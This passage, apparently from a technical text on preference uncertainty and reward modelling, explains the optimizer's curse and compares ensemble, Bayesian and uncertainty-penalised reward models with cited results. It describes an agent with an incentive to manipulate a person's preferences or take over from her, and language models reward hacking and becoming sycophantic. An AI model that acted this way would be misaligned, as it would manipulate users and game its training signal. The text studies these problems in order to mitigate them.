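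Some changes in a patient's preferences are predictable. Practitioners told Chajewska and colleagues that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome are more likely to assign a low value to having one. An analyst can let the distribution depend on such experiences, but this doesn't settle whether the agent should follow the preferences a patient has now or those she will have later. When an outcome is lasting, her later preferences deserve some weight too.

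In other cases, a person may have no settled preference until the question creates one. Suppose a patient would state a weight of 0.7 if the interviewer described survival first, and 0.5 if comfort came first. The distribution then describes the answers she would give in a particular interview, and she might not endorse the average of 0.6. The interviewer can ask in both orders and show her the discrepancy, so that she can form a considered view or say that she can't compare the options.

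Armstrong and Mindermann consider a further problem, in which an agent can replace what a person wants with something easier to satisfy. The agent is 99 per cent sure that her original preferences are the ones that count. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 1, and that after the change she would live in a way worth 0.95 by her original preferences. The change still raises the agent's expected utility if the new preferences, once satisfied, are worth more than about 6. Putting both sets of preferences on a common scale with a maximum of 1 removes this incentive, but the agent still has a reason to take over from someone who makes mistakes, because it could serve her original preferences better than she does. Judging the agent's influence by her earlier preferences helps, but designers must still distinguish manipulation from useful information.

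### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated utility, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose two treatments both have a true utility of 0.5, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, the higher estimate is 0.6, and in the fourth both are 0.4. The chosen treatment's estimate therefore averages 0.55, compared with its true utility of 0.5. With three such treatments, the average rises to 0.575.

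The effect can also change the decision. Suppose a hospital knows that an established treatment has a utility of 0.55. It is also considering ten new treatments, whose true utilities vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its estimates of these utilities have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.67, so an agent that accepts it without correction chooses the new treatment. But errors account for four-fifths of the variance in the estimates, so on average only a fifth of the highest estimate's excess over 0.5 is real, and that treatment's true utility averages 0.53. The hospital should keep the established treatment.

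A posterior mean makes this correction automatically by moving each estimate four-fifths of the way back to 0.5, but the correction works only if the assumed noise is right. An agent that assumed errors of 0.05 would move the estimate only halfway back, to 0.59, and would still choose wrongly.

### Bayesian and ensemble reward models

Reward hacking in language models is the same problem, and averaging several reward models only partly solves it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that if the reward models are right on average, training on the mean of n of them approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n. If they share a bias, training converges on behaviour that scores highly under the biased reward.

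In the earlier example with 100 equally good answers, a single reward model overrated the winner by about 2.5. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with standard deviation 0.6 and an independent part with standard deviation 0.8, so the total standard deviation is still 1. The mean of five models then overrates the winner by about 1.75, and the mean of infinitely many by about 1.5.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this limit. A language model learned school mathematics with the average judgement of four evaluators as its reward. The evaluators came from different model families, and one was the model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the proportion of correct answers improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

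Bayesian reward models do better on some tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward from non-negative hidden factors, with probability distributions over both the factors and their weights. The table gives the percentage of preferences that three kinds of reward model predicted correctly after training on 40,000 comparisons.

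| Test | Standard | Ensemble | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons of the same kind | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

On a test where the worse answers were made longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Duan and colleagues credit this partly to a prior that pushes most factors towards zero, so the improvement may come as much from using a simpler model as from accounting for uncertainty.

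The evidence is weaker for language models trained on these rewards. Duan and colleagues report that two models' average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the starting averages they print don't match the individual scores. When recalculated from those scores, the first model's average rises from 67.5 to 75.0, with two-thirds of the gain coming from a single trivia test. The second model's rises only from 62.1 to 62.3, which is lower than the average for four of the five alternative methods. Two human experts preferred the first trained model's answers to the original model's by 51 to 31 per cent, but they judged only 50 pairs.

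A direct penalty on uncertainty depends on measuring the uncertainty well. With an equally strong penalty, Yu and colleagues' accuracy on school mathematics was 81.0 per cent when they based the penalty on the reward model's own features and 74.9 per cent when they based it on a random network. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training damages calibration because it gives the same label to a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent one. They suggest recording the confidence of each judgement and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. *RewardUQ* found that the size of the underlying model and its starting point had the largest effects. Most earlier work started from general language models and would probably have done better with ones already tuned to predict rewards.

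*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for cautious choice, in which responses are ranked by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate. The guarantee requires data that cover the best responses, but not every possible one. Confidence bounds still depend on the response model, so they don't protect against an error that all the annotators share.

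New labels can correct such errors if the right outputs are labelled. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) used a small number of expert labels to recalibrate an automatic judge before training a language model against it. Labelling the model's ordinary outputs did not prevent reward hacking, but labelling outputs chosen to represent what training might lead the model to produce reduced it, both for clinical notes and in a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

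Other errors appear only during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that training on a preference model alone, for clinical counselling and creative writing, kept raising the score that model gave but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. They had a language model periodically inspect the responses and write penalties for bad habits that the preference model seemed to favour. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after they retrained the preference model on the habits already found.
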